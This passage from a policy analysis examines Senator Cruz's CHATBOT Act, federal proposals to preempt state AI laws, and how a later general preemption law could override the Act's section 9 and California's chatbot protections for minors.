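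The most recent proposal is a bill on the most advanced AI models that Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026. It would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The negotiators had not published a text.

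The effect on chatbots would depend on which state laws the bill overrode. If it overrode only laws about catastrophic risks, such as biological or nuclear threats, California's SB 243 would still apply. If it overrode every state law regulating the companies it covered, it could exempt ChatGPT and Gemini from SB 243, because OpenAI and Google are among the companies that build the most advanced models. A small companion app might then still have to follow California's rules, while the assistants most teenagers use would not.

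| Measure | Cruz's role | Effect on state child-safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Led the Senate version | Exempted general laws that did not overburden AI |
| SANDBOX Act, 2025 | Sponsor | None; it concerns federal regulations |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Attended the signing | Excluded from the law it asked advisers to draft |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Not an author | Would preserve general laws |
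| House AI draft, June 2026 | Not an author | Would preserve laws on use and deployment |
| KIDS Act, June 2026 | Planned to negotiate with the House | A minimum that states could exceed, according to Pallone |
| Senate AI draft, September 2026 | One of three negotiators | Not public |

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of these bills, and no general federal law had displaced state rules on AI. The next Congress may want stricter rules, but Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill will have to survive a possible veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. If Londono is right, members who want more protection and a president who wants fewer state rules will each have something to offer the other.

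### Is the bill part of a bargain?

Cruz presents the CHATBOT Act as a child-protection measure. In his prepared remarks for the August markup, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he spoke as the father of two teenage girls and said nothing was more important to him than protecting them from dangers online. His record gives this some support. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists him as the Senate sponsor of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. He introduced it with Klobuchar in 2024, a year before the fight over the moratorium, and Trump signed it in May 2025.

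The text of the CHATBOT Act supports him too. A senator who wanted to use the bill to weaken state law could have written a broader preemption clause or left out the sentence about greater protection. Schatz and Schiff, who both voted to remove the moratorium, signed on to the bill. Cantwell, one of the moratorium's leading critics, made no recorded objection when it went through committee. Carson's organisation endorses the bill while campaigning against preemption elsewhere.

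Other evidence suggests that the bill could help Cruz win votes for a general preemption law, whatever his reasons for writing it. In 2025 he offered an exemption for child safety to get Blackburn's vote. Cantwell called the amendment containing it "just another giveaway to tech companies", in effect saying that the language on children was there to win support for the moratorium. Her criticism of that amendment shows how Cruz has negotiated before, but it doesn't establish what he intends with the CHATBOT Act.

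Blackburn left the deal on the grounds that states should keep their powers until Congress protects children itself, so a federal child-safety law would remove one of her objections to taking those powers away. Similarly, Steinhauser told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and a package that included the CHATBOT Act would protect more than the House draft did. Neither has endorsed preempting state laws in exchange for this bill, and Steinhauser might reject the offer as far too little.

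Cruz's schedule in 2026 fits either explanation. Stan reports that Cruz cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child-safety legislation, and that he said in September the committee might hold a markup. He may have thought that children should come first, or he may have expected a bill overriding state laws to be easier to pass once the committee had approved protections for children.

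Cruz probably wants both to protect children and to preempt state laws, and the second aim does not make the first insincere. So far he has kept the two separate, since the CHATBOT Act went through committee without a general preemption clause. If party leaders later put it in the same package as the Senate AI draft, a senator who supported its parental controls would have to accept or reject the limits on states along with them.

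### How a later law could undo section 9

Section 9 would be little help to states in that situation. Its opening words, "Nothing in this Act shall be construed", limit it to how courts read the CHATBOT Act. It does not give states a permanent right to regulate chatbots, and one Congress cannot stop a later one from changing the law.

If Congress passed the CHATBOT Act in 2027 and, a year later, a general law forbidding states to enforce any rule that specifically regulates AI systems, California could no longer enforce Adam's Law. The state might object that section 9 allows greater protection for children, but a court would answer that the general law, not the CHATBOT Act, had displaced the state's rules. The result would be the same if the general law came first, because section 9 would not revive state laws that the general law had already blocked.

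The CHATBOT Act's duties would remain in force throughout, and they would become the most that the law required of a chatbot company instead of the minimum. A 16-year-old in California would still need a parent's consent, and her notifications would stay off if her parents did not open a family account. But she would lose the state's two-hour default and its rules against simulated romance, and her family could no longer sue under the state's chatbot laws.

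An exemption for child safety could preserve state laws protecting minors, but how many would depend on its wording. An exemption for "generally applicable" laws, like the one in the 2025 amendment, could preserve ordinary consumer protection statutes but none of the companion chatbot laws. An exemption for laws protecting "children" would leave out teenagers if it used the CHATBOT Act's definition, and teenagers made up most of the best-known cases. If the exemption required that state laws not unduly burden AI companies, those companies would have grounds to challenge each law.

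Congress could avoid these problems by exempting state laws that protect anyone under 18 from harm by a chatbot, including laws that apply only to AI and laws that let families sue. The exemption would also need to cover rules for all users, such as SB 243's suicide protocol, at least where they protect minors. A senator who wants the CHATBOT Act to add to state law should ask for this exemption in any general preemption bill, because section 9 cannot provide it.
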